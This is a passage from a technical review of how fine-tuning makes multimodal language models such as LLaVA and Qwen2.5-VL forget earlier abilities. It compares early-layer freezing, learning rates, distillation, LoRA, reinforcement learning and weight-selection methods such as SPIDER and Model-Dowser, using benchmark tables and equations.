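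Bypassing five layers at a time did the most harm around layer 8 in LLaVA, layer 12 in InternVL2 and layer 16 in OneVision. All three come after the first six layers, although layer 8 is in the first third of LLaVA's decoder.

The conflict with the knockout results may come partly from what each study measured. An answer whose probability falls by 60%, from 0.9 to 0.36, can still be the most likely answer, in which case the benchmark score would not fall. The nine-layer windows also included layers around layer 8, which the six-layer bypass did not. Model size is a less likely explanation, because bypassing layers gave similar results in LLaVA-13B.

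Fan and colleagues went further and trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which the image tokens enter the decoder at a later layer:

| Image tokens enter at | General questions | Text in images | Locating objects | Avoiding hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start (ordinary LLaVA) | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Layer 4 | 58.7 | 36.6 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 53.2 |
| Layer 6 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 52.9 |
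| Layer 8 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 | 51.9 |
| Layer 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 | 51.3 |

When the image entered at layer 6, the score on general questions fell by less than a point and the model located objects better. These versions had learned to work with late entry, so the table shows only that a model can do without early visual processing, and ordinary LLaVA may still do such processing. In the ordinary model, the share of object tokens whose vectors resemble the name of their object rises from about 2% at the input to about 10% after layer 7. In the late-entry versions, this change is spread over later layers.

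Fan and colleagues also suggest why early layers would change image vectors so little. Image vectors are much longer than word vectors when they enter the decoder, so whatever an early layer adds to them is relatively small. When they shrank the image vectors to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed them much more, but the model performed worse at image understanding.

All this weakens the claim that early layers are essential for combining image and text, but it does not show that training them is safe. A skipped layer adds nothing to the residual stream, while a fine-tuned layer may add something that disrupts later layers, even if the model could do without that layer.

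### Early layers may matter more for the question

The same early layers are essential for text. In the study of bypassed layers, skipping just a few of them for text-only prompts reduced performance on language tasks almost to chance. The proposed explanation, which draws on earlier work, is that these layers combine word pieces into words and phrases, a step image vectors don't need.

Early layers may also identify the task. *VisiPruner* (2025), which shares several authors with the late-entry study, finds no meaningful flow of information between image and text in these layers. It applies the output matrix to the last token's vector partway through the decoder to see which words get high scores. "Number" scored highly at layer 10 for a question beginning "How many cars", and "type" did at layer 7 for one beginning "What kind of". This shows that the vector contains information about the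 task, but not that later layers rely on it.

If they do rely on it, this would explain LLaVA's collapse after caption training better than early image fusion does. Layers 7 and 10 are among the 12 that stayed frozen when Hwang and colleagues trained only the last 20. Caption training may therefore have weakened the model's recognition of the task only when those 12 layers were trained too, but no one has checked. Skipping a layer also changes the model far more than fine-tuning that layer does, so text processing can depend on early layers and still not be easily damaged by fine-tuning.

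Some text-only scores from partial fine-tuning bear on this. The study of bypassed layers also trained LLaVA-7B to follow instructions about images in three ways: with every decoder layer trainable, with only layers 6 to 16 trainable, and with only the layers outside that range. It then tested each version on six text benchmarks:

| Layers trained | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
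| All | 60.5 | 41.6 | 62.4 |
| 6 to 16 | 61.4 | 41.4 | 61.9 |
| 0 to 5 and 17 to 31 | 41.9 | 35.5 | 57.8 |

Training the outer layers hurt text performance more than training the whole decoder, so the number of trained layers cannot explain the loss. One possibility is a mismatch of the kind in premise 3. The frozen middle layers received altered inputs from the early layers and could not adapt, whereas in the full run they could. But the outer layers include late ones, and their run also trained the word vectors and the output matrix, so the early layers may not be the cause. Nearly all the loss came from the two benchmarks in the table, so a general failure of text processing is also unlikely. OneVision-4B showed no such loss, with averages between 69.3 and 69.4 in all three versions.

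### Alignment in layers 1 to 25

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLaVAFlow* that fine-tuning disrupts the process by which an image vector gradually acquires a meaning in words. In one example, the original LLaVA turns a patch showing a cat into a vector that favours the word "cat", but a model tuned with an existing method does not.

Their remedy is to tune LLaVA-1.5 while a frozen copy of the original acts as a teacher. In both models, a small module compares the vectors entering the decoder, $h_0$, with those leaving it, $h_L$:

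$$F = \tilde{h}_L \tilde{h}_0^{\top} + \frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}}$$

The tildes mark normalised vectors, $D$ is their dimension, and $Q$ and $K$ are learned projections of $\tilde{h}_L$ and $\tilde{h}_0$. Each entry of $F$ measures how strongly one output position relates to one input position. One added loss term trains the tuned model so that its $F$ shares more information with the teacher's, and another trains the module to discard irrelevant detail.

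The method reduced forgetting but did not prevent it. With rank-64 LoRA on ScienceQA, the average on four held-out benchmarks fell from 61.1 to 55.7 without the method and to 58.1 with it. The score on ScienceQA itself was a point higher with the method. After training on COCO captions, the held-out average was 49.4 without the method and 51.7 with it.

Yuan and colleagues also measured how similar the vectors at image positions were to those at text positions in each layer. After ScienceQA training, the similarity in their model stayed close to the original model's in layers 1 to 25 and diverged after that. They interpret this as general knowledge surviving in the earlier layers while the later ones adapt to the task. They took this division between layers from previous studies and did not test it.

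The curves are weak evidence that early layers are vulnerable. Layers 1 to 25 make up most of the decoder, so the result doesn't single out the early part. The average similarity between image and text can also stay the same while the vectors change, for example if they all rotate together. The loss compares only the decoder's input and output, so the method could have protected old abilities in some other way. Zhu and colleagues trained the first 23 of 28 layers and kept most of their model's general abilities, though they did not check whether image-text alignment survived.

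### What has been measured

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Early outputs reach all later layers, which learned from the old outputs | Follows from the architecture and the training history |
| Equal weight changes shift the output more when they are early | Not measured in these models |
| The question's tokens take in the image in the earliest layers | Measured, with conflicting results |
| Text processing needs the early layers | Measured by skipping them |
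| Fine-tuning early layers damages the model's recognition of the task | Inferred |
| Stable image-text alignment in layers 1 to 25 prevents forgetting | Inferred from a method that improved both |

Testing the second claim would take little compute and no fine-tuning. Researchers could add random noise to one decoder layer at a time, scaled to the same fraction of each layer's weight magnitude, and record both the change in the output and the held-out score. Much greater damage from noise in the first 12 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B than in the last 12 would provide the missing evidence for the argument from position. If the damage was similar, the explanation would have to be the particular changes that fine-tuning makes to the early layers.

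## Limiting how far the model moves: learning rate, data, distillation and reinforcement learning

A tiny change to any layer does little harm, so how far fine-tuning moves a model may matter more than which layers it updates. This distance can mean the difference between the old and new weights or between the old and new answers. The two are related, but a small change in weights can change the answers substantially.

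### The learning rate

The simplest way to keep a model close to its starting point is to take smaller steps. Hwang and colleagues fully fine-tuned the last 20 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B at three learning rates, with these results:

| Learning rate | ImageNet-R: held-out | ImageNet-R: target | COCO: held-out | COCO: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.0 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 40.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 | 90.1 | 46.9 | 97.7 |
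| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 29.2 | 89.7 | 57.3 | 100.0 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 52.5 | 89.5 | 59.4 | 109.9 |

On ImageNet-R, changing the learning rate moved the held-out score by 47 points and the target score by less than one. Cutting the middle rate to a quarter of its value raised the held-out score by 23 points, slightly more than the 20 gained by freezing the first 12 layers. On COCO, the lowest rate produced the best captions and the least forgetting.

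Many settings of the weights can probably solve the same narrow task, and a low learning rate tends to reach one close to the original weights. It doesn't prevent all forgetting, however. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-R at the lowest rate, the score on the English version of MMBench, which is multiple-choice, was almost unchanged at 64.4, but the score on OKVQA, which requires a word or phrase, fell from 58.0 to 34.0. ImageNet-R trains the model to name objects, so it may have kept naming them when the question required a different answer.

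### Small steps through the whole decoder

Li and colleagues argue that forgetting in multimodal models mostly comes from training too aggressively. They compared seven ways of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B on their multiple-choice ImageNet questions, each for one epoch. The original model answered 80.1% of these questions correctly. The last column gives the change on unfamiliar images with unfamiliar questions, in points:

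| Part trained | Method and learning rate | ImageNet accuracy | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Full, 10⁻⁵ | 91.6% | −33.6 |
| Decoder | Full, 10⁻⁶ | 91.4% | −1.5 |
| Decoder | LoRA, 10⁻⁴ | 91.1% | −3.0 |
| Vision encoder | Full, 10⁻⁵ | 91.1% | −2.8 |
| Vision encoder | Full, 10⁻⁶ | 91.0% | +0.5 |
| Projector | Full, 10⁻⁵ | 89.7% | −0.3 |
| Projector | Full, 10⁻⁶ | 86.9% | +0.1 |

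Only the first recipe caused severe forgetting, and only projector training reduced ImageNet accuracy by more than a point.

The run in the second row updated the whole decoder, including the early layers. Under the same recipe, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model that collapsed in the depth sweep, lost 3.7 points while its ImageNet accuracy rose from 65.5% to 91.4%. Updating the early layers is therefore not enough to make this model collapse.

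The drop in LLaVA's score may understate how much it forgot, though. The model started at 41.5% on tests where guessing scores about 25%, so it lost nearly a quarter of its margin over guessing. The training questions and the tests also both called for a single letter, which would hide the kind of format change that probably caused much of the collapse in the sweep. A separate Qwen run partly addresses this format problem. It was trained on open-ended pathology questions, yet its accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark VMCBench fell only from 75.2% to 74.2%.

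The learning rate is also an imperfect measure of how far the weights move. Over about 80,000 updates at 10⁻⁶, a weight could in principle move 0.08, ten times as far as it could in Hwang and colleagues' main runs. Presumably most of the steps cancelled out, but Li and colleagues do not report how far the weights actually moved.

The low rate also worked on unusual images. Qwen's accuracy at identifying blood cells under a microscope rose from 18.2% to 84.3%, while its score on the general tests fell by 0.6 points. On surgical instruments, its accuracy rose from 25.6% to 51.3%, and its general score fell by 0.3 points. The low rate did not need a huge dataset to match the high one. With 0.25% of the ImageNet data, the low rate reached 82.0% and the high rate reached 81.8%.

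### New questions about familiar images

A low learning rate did not prevent Qwen's ten-point drop on ImageWikiQA. To find out why, Li and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with the name of the object in the picture. For example, a question about where a beaver lives would include "beaver" as an option.

This change lowered accuracy from 53.25% to 42.05% before fine-tuning, and from 42.95% to 5.55% after it. The fine-tuned model had learned to choose the object's name whatever the question. If it had only lost its facts about beavers, it would have guessed and scored about 25%. The test does not show how much of the ten-point loss on the ordinary questions came from this tendency, because those questions don't include the object's name as an option.

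Li and colleagues remedied this by replacing half of the ImageNet questions with one of three other datasets, keeping the number of updates fixed. Flower classification barely helped, since it requires the same kind of answer as ImageNet. OCR-VQA's reading questions helped more. LLaVA-665K, a broad collection of instructions about images, helped most. It greatly improved performance on ImageWikiQA and lowered ImageNet accuracy by about one point. Raising LLaVA-665K's share to 70% brought no further gain on ImageWikiQA.

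The added images did not have to resemble ImageNet photographs. The benefit seems to come from training the model to read the question, much as varied answer styles helped in Chen and colleagues' experiments. This makes the remedy practical, since someone fine-tuning on bird photographs can mix in public instruction data without needing the model's original training data.

### When the task requires new facts

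A low learning rate is a worse choice when a model has a lot to learn. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught text models facts about 200 invented authors. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 53.5% on multiple-choice questions about these authors. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 83.5% but lowered the model's average on four general benchmarks by 9.6 points. A small fixed learning rate reduced that drop to 1.5 points, but the model reached only 65.8% on the new facts.

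ImageNet was an easier case, because Qwen2.5-VL could already answer most of its questions and training was very long. A model has to learn invented facts from scratch, and it may fail to do so with small weight updates.

Prashant and colleagues propose varying the rate instead. They derive a limit on how much one update can raise the loss on old tasks:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{\mathcal{L}} + C_2\,\eta^2 \mathcal{L}$$

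Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the current batch of new examples, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network. The length of an update is the learning rate times the length of the gradient. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the reference answer, and that gap is at most proportional to the square root of the loss. Answers to which the model assigns low probability have a high loss, so they permit larger and more damaging updates.

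Their method, FINCH, keeps the first term constant by setting

$$\eta = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}}$$

where $\kappa$ sets the overall scale. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1, and a batch with a loss of 0.25 gets twice that rate, up to a cap. In practice the method uses a running average of the loss. Ordinary schedules do roughly the opposite after a brief warm-up, since they use their highest rates early on, when the loss is also high.

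With FINCH, Qwen3-4B reached 83.3% on the new facts and its general average rose by 0.1 points. Llama-3-8B's general average fell by 1.2 points instead of 9.0, and it learned slightly better. These results are stronger evidence for the method than the theorem, which gives only a worst-case limit with unknown constants. They come from text models, and multimodal models may respond differently.

### Distillation from the earlier model

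A more direct approach is to penalise changes in the answers themselves. Learning without Forgetting, which Li and Hoiem introduced in 2016 for image classifiers, does this by keeping a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. Zhu and colleagues adapted it to multimodal models with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(z_j^{\text{old}}/\tau\big)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(z_j/\tau\big)\Big)$$

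The first term is the usual loss on the new task. In the second, $z_j^{\text{old}}$ and $z_j$ are the teacher's and the current model's scores for every vocabulary token at answer position $j$. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two sets are identical. The temperature $\tau$ flattens the probabilities so that unlikely tokens count for more. For example, a temperature of 2 changes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. Zhu and colleagues used a temperature of 2 and set $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty, to 1.

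The method needs no old data because it compares teacher and student on the new task's examples. In a sequence of tasks, the teacher is the model saved just before the current task, so the method also preserves skills from earlier stages.

These are the results for the task order that ends with clocks. All three methods changed only the decoder's MLPs, and speed is in training examples per second:

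| Method | Learning | Final average on the five tasks | Held-out after counting | Held-out at the end | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 43.9 | 76.4 | 76.4 | – |
| Full MLP training | +32.0 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 1.44 |
| The same with distillation | +29.5 | 71.0 | 75.3 | 75.9 | 0.81 |
| LoRA | +20.0 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 1.27 |

Distillation cut the final held-out loss from 3.6 points to 0.5. It slowed learning a little, but the model kept more of what it learned, so it finished only a point behind on the five tasks. It also largely prevented training on counting from damaging accuracy on medical questions, which was 35.0% after the counting stage, compared with 17.0% without distillation. Zhu and colleagues report that distillation worked better than replaying examples from earlier target tasks.

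Even with this protection, the score on RealWorldQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday scenes, fell from 67.8 to 59.6 during training on the counting task. The teacher also uses memory and slows training by 44%. Freezing the MLP's down matrix gave a slightly better result in the same task order without a teacher.

Distillation also reduced the change in what the late layers' MLPs contributed to the output, even though it froze no layers. Training the late layers therefore does not have to cause a large shift in them.

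### LoRA restricts direction more than distance

Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that in text models LoRA both learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. LoRA is known for protecting old abilities because it trains few weights, but its low rank limits only the directions in which a weight matrix can change. LoRA's two small matrices can still grow until their product makes a large change.

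In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, LoRA protected the held-out score well until the last stage, when training on clocks cut it from 75.9 to 72.2. The document-reading score fell from 84.4 to 74.1. The model read only 33.7% of clocks correctly, compared with 74.0% after full MLP training. In the invented-author experiment, LoRA learned nearly as much as full fine-tuning and forgot not much less, losing 7.4 points on the general benchmarks compared with 9.6.

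Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, obtained better results from single LoRA runs on Janus-Pro-7B, a model that can generate images as well as answer questions about them. They chose tasks that the original model handled poorly, such as predicting Welsh text or drawing in an anime style, so that the model would have to change to succeed.

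Training on Welsh cut perplexity on unseen Welsh text from 40.7 to 9.6 and changed the adapted weights by 1.9% of their original size. Scores on general knowledge and image questions changed little, as did the images the model generated. Most runs included a KL penalty that kept the outputs close to the original model's. The penalty doesn't require a second copy of the model, because switching off the adapter recovers the original. But a run on poetry without the penalty also left other abilities nearly intact, with only a small dip on one visual benchmark, so the penalty cannot be the main reason single runs caused so little forgetting.

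The picture changed when Colasurdo and colleagues trained the same adapter on three tasks in a row. This table follows perplexity on general English text, which was 13.7 for the original model:

| Order of training | Stage | General-text perplexity | Relative weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh first | Welsh | 12.2 | 1.90% |
| | Anime images | 229.8 | 2.76% |
| | Medical text | 12.1 | 3.33% |
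| Medical text first | Medical text | 11.9 | 1.48% |
| | Anime images | 1,950 | 2.39% |
| | Welsh | 12.4 | 3.17% |

Image training left the model writing only blank space when it followed text training, but did no such harm when it started from the original model. The third stage then restored English, even though it moved the weights still further from the original. The training order with the smaller weight change after image training also suffered more damage. So in these runs, the distance the weights moved from the original was a poor predictor of forgetting.

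The KL penalty had failed to prevent the collapse because it covered only the type of output being trained, so nothing constrained the text outputs during the image stage. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth reduced the damage but still left Welsh perplexity at 669, compared with 40.7 for the original model. Adding a penalty on the text outputs worked much better. General-text perplexity stayed at 13.5, and the model learned the anime style just as well.

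The penalty did not preserve the model's Welsh, which ended at a perplexity of 168.8. It pulled the model towards the original, which was poor at Welsh. Using a copy saved after the Welsh stage as the teacher, as in Zhu and colleagues' version of distillation, might have preserved the language.

Reusing one adapter may also have contributed to the collapse. Li and colleagues instead merged each adapter into the model before starting a new one. After training on five specialist domains in sequence, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 65.1% accuracy on them, compared with 28.5% in the benchmark's own plain LoRA runs. Full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ reached 66.9%. But this sequence never switched between writing text and generating images, and the experiment did not test the model's general abilities.

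### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else supplied. In reinforcement learning, it produces several answers of its own, a rule scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The model can therefore learn only from answers it already has some chance of producing.

Suppose the original model answers the harbour question with "3" 60% of the time, "three" 10% of the time and something wrong 30% of the time. If both correct forms earn the reward, the closest model that is always right keeps their six-to-one ratio, and its KL divergence from the original is ln(1/0.7), or 0.36. If the only answer in a supervised dataset is "three", the fully trained model is equally accurate, but its divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.3.

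Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *RL's Razor*. They report that forgetting correlates with the KL divergence between the original and tuned models, and that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to find solutions with a small divergence.

In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL multimodal models on a task that was new to the models. They cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled them and asked the models to give each piece's original position. Before fine-tuning, the models solved none of the 100 test puzzles.

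For reinforcement learning, the model wrote four answers to each puzzle. The reward $r_i$ combined the share of correct positions, a bonus for a perfect solution and a point for the right format. Training then weighted each answer by its advantage over the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The researchers compared this with supervised training on three datasets. One contained only the correct answers, one added reasoning written by GPT-4o, and one contained correct solutions written by the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

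| Measure | Original | Reinforcement learning | Answers only | GPT-4o's reasoning | Qwen's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | – | 27,360 | 400 | 4,100 | 3,000 |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 0 | 75 | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| RefCOCO (locating objects) | 90.0 | 89.4 | 32.9 | 52.5 | 81.4 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 94.4 | 94.4 | 67.1 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| MMStar (general questions) | 62.8 | 64.4 | 0.0 | 59.1 | 60.4 |
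| POPE (object present or not) | 86.2 | 86.0 | 16.3 | 74.1 | 83.1 |
| MMMU (college-level exams) | 51.3 | 50.0 | 22.4 | 46.1 | 48.8 |

Reinforcement learning caused almost no forgetting, but its training settings gave it an advantage over supervised training. It used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a KL penalty, while supervised training used 10⁻⁵ and no penalty. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the same tenfold difference in learning rate was the difference between a mild loss and a collapse.

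The three supervised runs are easier to compare because they use the same settings. Training on Qwen's own reasoning lowered the RefCOCO score by 8.6 points and training on GPT-4o's lowered it by 37.5, although the two runs learned the puzzles about equally well. The choice of training answers therefore accounts for much of the difference. The smaller gap between the last column and reinforcement learning could come from the learning rate, the penalty or the algorithm.

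Some of the damage in the answers-only run was again a change of format. The puzzle's solution is a list of numbers, and after training, the model often gave a bare list of numbers when asked to locate an object, instead of the labelled coordinates the benchmark expects. Scores of 0.0 on MMStar and 16.3 on POPE also suggest replies in the wrong format.

Reasoning from a model that had not mastered the task was also useful for training. In another test, Zhang and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning after one epoch, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of puzzles. They paired its reasoning with the correct answers and trained the original model on these examples. The original model learned the puzzles about as well as before and forgot much less than when it was trained on GPT-4o's reasoning.

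One reason likely answers do less damage is that they have a low loss, and so produce smaller gradients. Zhang and colleagues add an argument about direction. If a model takes one small training step on example $u$, the log-probability of another example $v$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(v) \approx \eta\,\nabla \log \pi(v) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(u)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer. Swapping $u$ and $v$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so each example helps or harms the other equally. If the original training made an answer likely, then learning that answer should tend to support the old knowledge in return.

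However, this symmetry holds only for a given set of weights, and the weights changed throughout the original training. The argument therefore works only if the relations between examples stay fairly stable. An answer may also be likely because of earlier training data unrelated to the ability at risk. So the argument explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

A text-only experiment gave similar results. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on new mathematics problems, its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 80.6 to 80.5 with reinforcement learning, to 80.0 with supervised training on its own reasoning, and to 64.4 with supervised training on GPT-4o's reasoning. Supervised training on its own reasoning gave the best result on the new problems, 53.4 compared with 49.3 for reinforcement learning.

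Generating suitable answers can be slow (the jigsaw puzzles took 27,360 steps), and the model must produce some answers worth rewarding. Partial credit made that possible for the puzzles, but it is harder with facts the model has never seen, such as the biography of an invented author. Prashant and colleagues similarly argue that distillation methods that train on the student's own answers struggle when the original model gives the relevant answers very low probability.

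## Choosing which weights may change

A lower learning rate reduces how much every weight changes. Another approach changes only some weights and keeps the rest at their original values, on the assumption that a narrow task requires changing only a few. In post-merging, these weights are selected after ordinary fine-tuning, when the original weights are combined with the tuned ones. In sparse fine-tuning, they are selected earlier, and only those weights are trained.

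### Merging after training

Suppose a weight has the value $\theta_0$ in the original model and $\theta_1$ after fine-tuning. The simplest merge is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + m\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

where $m$ is 1 if the merged model keeps the change and 0 if it discards it. The early methods differ mainly in how they set $m$.

DARE drops weight changes from fine-tuning at random, each with probability $p$, and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Language Models are Super Mario* to combine several fine-tuned text models. With $p = 0.9$, a hundred changes of 0.001 become about ten changes of 0.01, and their sum stays near 0.1. Each unit in a network adds up thousands of inputs, so its output stays roughly what it was after fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% or even 99% of the changes without harming the tuned models' abilities.

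A merged model that behaves like the fine-tuned one should also have forgotten as much, and Hwang and colleagues found that it had. After they fine-tuned the last 20 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B on ImageNet-R, its held-out score was 29.2, and after merging with DARE it was 28.0.

Grafting, which Panigrahi and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the mask itself to lower the loss on the new task. This takes about twice the memory of ordinary fine-tuning.

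Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Model Tailor*, designed a merge for multimodal models. After fine-tuning, they give each weight two scores:

$$s_\Delta = |\theta_1 - \theta_0|, \qquad s_\varepsilon = \frac{(\theta_1 - \theta_0)^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{mm}}$$

The first score is the size of the change in a weight. The second estimates how much the loss on the new task would rise if weight $m$ returned to its original value. This estimate uses $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, which describes how steeply the loss curves. The method rescales both scores to the same range, averages them in adjustable proportions, keeps the top tenth of the changes in each layer and discards the rest.

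A last step adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the discarded changes. For example, if two inputs to a unit are nearly always equal and the merge discards a change of 0.2 to the weight on one, adding 0.2 to the weight on the other restores the unit's output.

In their main LLaVA test, Zhu, Sun and colleagues trained the projector and the last 12 decoder layers on Flickr30k captions. The average score on eight held-out benchmarks fell from 65.5 to 54.7. Model Tailor raised it to 60.2 and lowered the caption score only from 77.1 to 75.4. Grafting raised the held-out average slightly more, to 62.0, but lowered the caption score to 58.2. DARE nearly restored the original model, with a held-out average of 64.4 and a caption score of 25.6. This result contradicts DARE's behaviour in the later tests and is what one would expect if the surviving changes had not been scaled up.

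Both of Model Tailor's scores measure importance for the new task. The method helps preserve old abilities only by restoring nine-tenths of the weights to their original values.

### SPIDER: choosing during training

Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn from Downstream and Be Yourself in Multimodal Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, introduced SPIDER, which compares each weight's importance for old and new tasks while training is under way. Its measure for the old tasks, $I$, is the size of the original weight. Its measure for the new task, $G$, is the size of the gradient, accumulated over training. SPIDER standardises both and squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. It then blends the current weight $w$ with the original weight $w^*$:

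$$w \leftarrow M w + (1 - M)\,w^*, \qquad M = \begin{cases} \min\!\left(1, \dfrac{G/(G+I)}{\text{mean}}\right) & \text{if } G > I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The mean is the average of $G/(G+I)$ over the weights with $G > I$. If a weight has $G = 0.6$ and $I = 0.4$, and the mean is 0.75, then $M = 0.6/0.75 = 0.8$ and the weight keeps 80% of its change. SPIDER trains only the weights with $G > I$, which are about half of all the weights. It also has to store the gradient history and the mask, which triples the memory for the trained weights.

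An ablation by Huang and colleagues on VILA, a 3-billion-parameter model, separates the parts of the method. They trained the last two decoder layers on Flickr30k:

| Weights that may change | Held-out score | Caption score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.4 | 55.4 |
| All | 47.0 | 66.7 |
| A random half | 51.7 | 70.2 |
| Those with $G > I$, no blending | 52.7 | 73.4 |
| Those with $G > I$, with blending | 55.4 | 83.5 |

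Choosing which weights could change raised the held-out score by only one point over a random half, and blending raised it by more. The scores in the random-half row are identical to those of a baseline that draws a new random half at every step, so the row may not represent a fixed mask.

### Model-Dowser: choosing before training

Model-Dowser, a method from Hwang and colleagues, selects the trainable weights once, before fine-tuning on the new task begins. It is designed to find the weights whose changes would disturb the model's output least, and it needs no training data, old or new, to select them.

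First, the model generates 64 text prompts by continuing random tokens from its vocabulary. The researchers then run it on each prompt and record the size of every input activation, $|h_j|$.

Next they need the output sensitivity $\|J_i\|$, which measures how strongly the whole output responds to the value $z_i$ inside a layer. Computing it exactly would take one backward pass per output number. Instead, they multiply each output by a random sign, add up the results and run one backward pass from the total to find how fast it changes with $z_i$. The square of that rate, averaged over all possible choices of signs, equals $\|J_i\|^2$.

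If an output has two numbers that respond to $z_i$ at rates of 3 and 4, its true sensitivity is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Adding the rates with each of the four possible pairs of signs gives 7, −1, 1 and −7, whose squares average 25, or $5^2$. In practice Hwang and colleagues average the absolute values, because squares of very small numbers can round to zero in low-precision arithmetic. Here that gives 4 instead of 5, but they prove that the average is always between 71% and 100% of the true sensitivity. They use eight sign vectors per prompt, or 512 backward passes in all, and each pass covers every layer.

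The importance score is then the average over prompts of

$$S_{ij} = \|J_i\| \cdot |W_{ij}| \cdot |h_j|$$

One method ranks the weights within each layer, lets the lowest-scoring 10% change and freezes the rest. Training then proceeds as usual, except that a fixed mask sets the gradients of the frozen weights to zero.

Three invented weights show how the score works:

| Weight | Sensitivity | Size | Activation | Score |
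|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.04 |
| C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

If only one weight may change, it should be C. Choosing by size alone would select A, the smallest weight, even though it has the highest score. Raising A by 0.01 would move the output by about 0.08, forty times as much as the same change to C.

The size term is doubtful because the theorem behind the method concerns how much a weight changes, while the score uses the size of the weight itself. Fine-tuning can move a small weight as far as a large one. If A's size were 0.001 instead of 0.01, its score would fall to 0.008, below C's, and the method would train it, even though changing it by 0.01 would disturb the output just as much as before.

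Hwang and colleagues tested the score without its sensitivity term. On COCO captions, with the last 20 layers of LLaVA open to training, the held-out score fell from 59.1 to 58.4 and the caption score from 123.6 to 116.0. The sensitivity term therefore improved captioning more than it reduced forgetting.

The probing prompts contain no images. Scores from these prompts ranked the weights much as scores from real benchmark questions did (Spearman correlation 0.89), but those questions were also text. Adding images of random noise gave a correlation of 0.88. The effect of real photographs on the ranking is therefore unknown, although image vectors make up most of the decoder's input in normal use.

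### Results with 20 layers trained

Each cell below gives the held-out score, the target score and the H-score, all from tests in which only the last 20 decoder layers could change:

| Method | LLaVA, COCO | LLaVA, ImageNet-R | NVILA, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.0 / 40.3 / 48.5 | 61.0 / 16.3 / 25.8 | 62.3 / 22.2 / 32.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 57.3 / 100.0 / 72.9 | 29.2 / 89.7 / 44.0 | 21.7 / 92.3 / 35.2 |
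| DARE | 56.9 / 99.1 / 72.3 | 28.0 / 89.8 / 42.7 | 21.5 / 92.4 / 34.9 |
| Grafting | 60.1 / 81.6 / 69.2 | 60.7 / 67.3 / 63.8 | 26.1 / 90.0 / 40.4 |
| Model Tailor | 58.7 / 106.7 / 75.8 | 41.6 / 84.3 / 55.7 | 33.4 / 80.3 / 47.2 |
| SPIDER | 59.2 / 103.1 / 75.2 | 48.4 / 89.3 / 62.8 | 45.1 / 91.9 / 60.5 |
| Model-Dowser | 59.1 / 123.6 / 79.9 | 57.4 / 88.8 / 69.7 | 58.8 / 90.3 / 71.2 |

Model-Dowser has the best H-score in every column. On LLaVA, Grafting kept slightly more of the old abilities but learned much less.

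The comparison with SPIDER is uneven, because SPIDER trained half the weights and Model-Dowser a tenth. When Hwang and colleagues used Model-Dowser to train half the weights on COCO, it scored 58.6 on the held-out benchmarks and 101.4 on captions, slightly below SPIDER on both. So Model-Dowser's lead on COCO came from training fewer weights.

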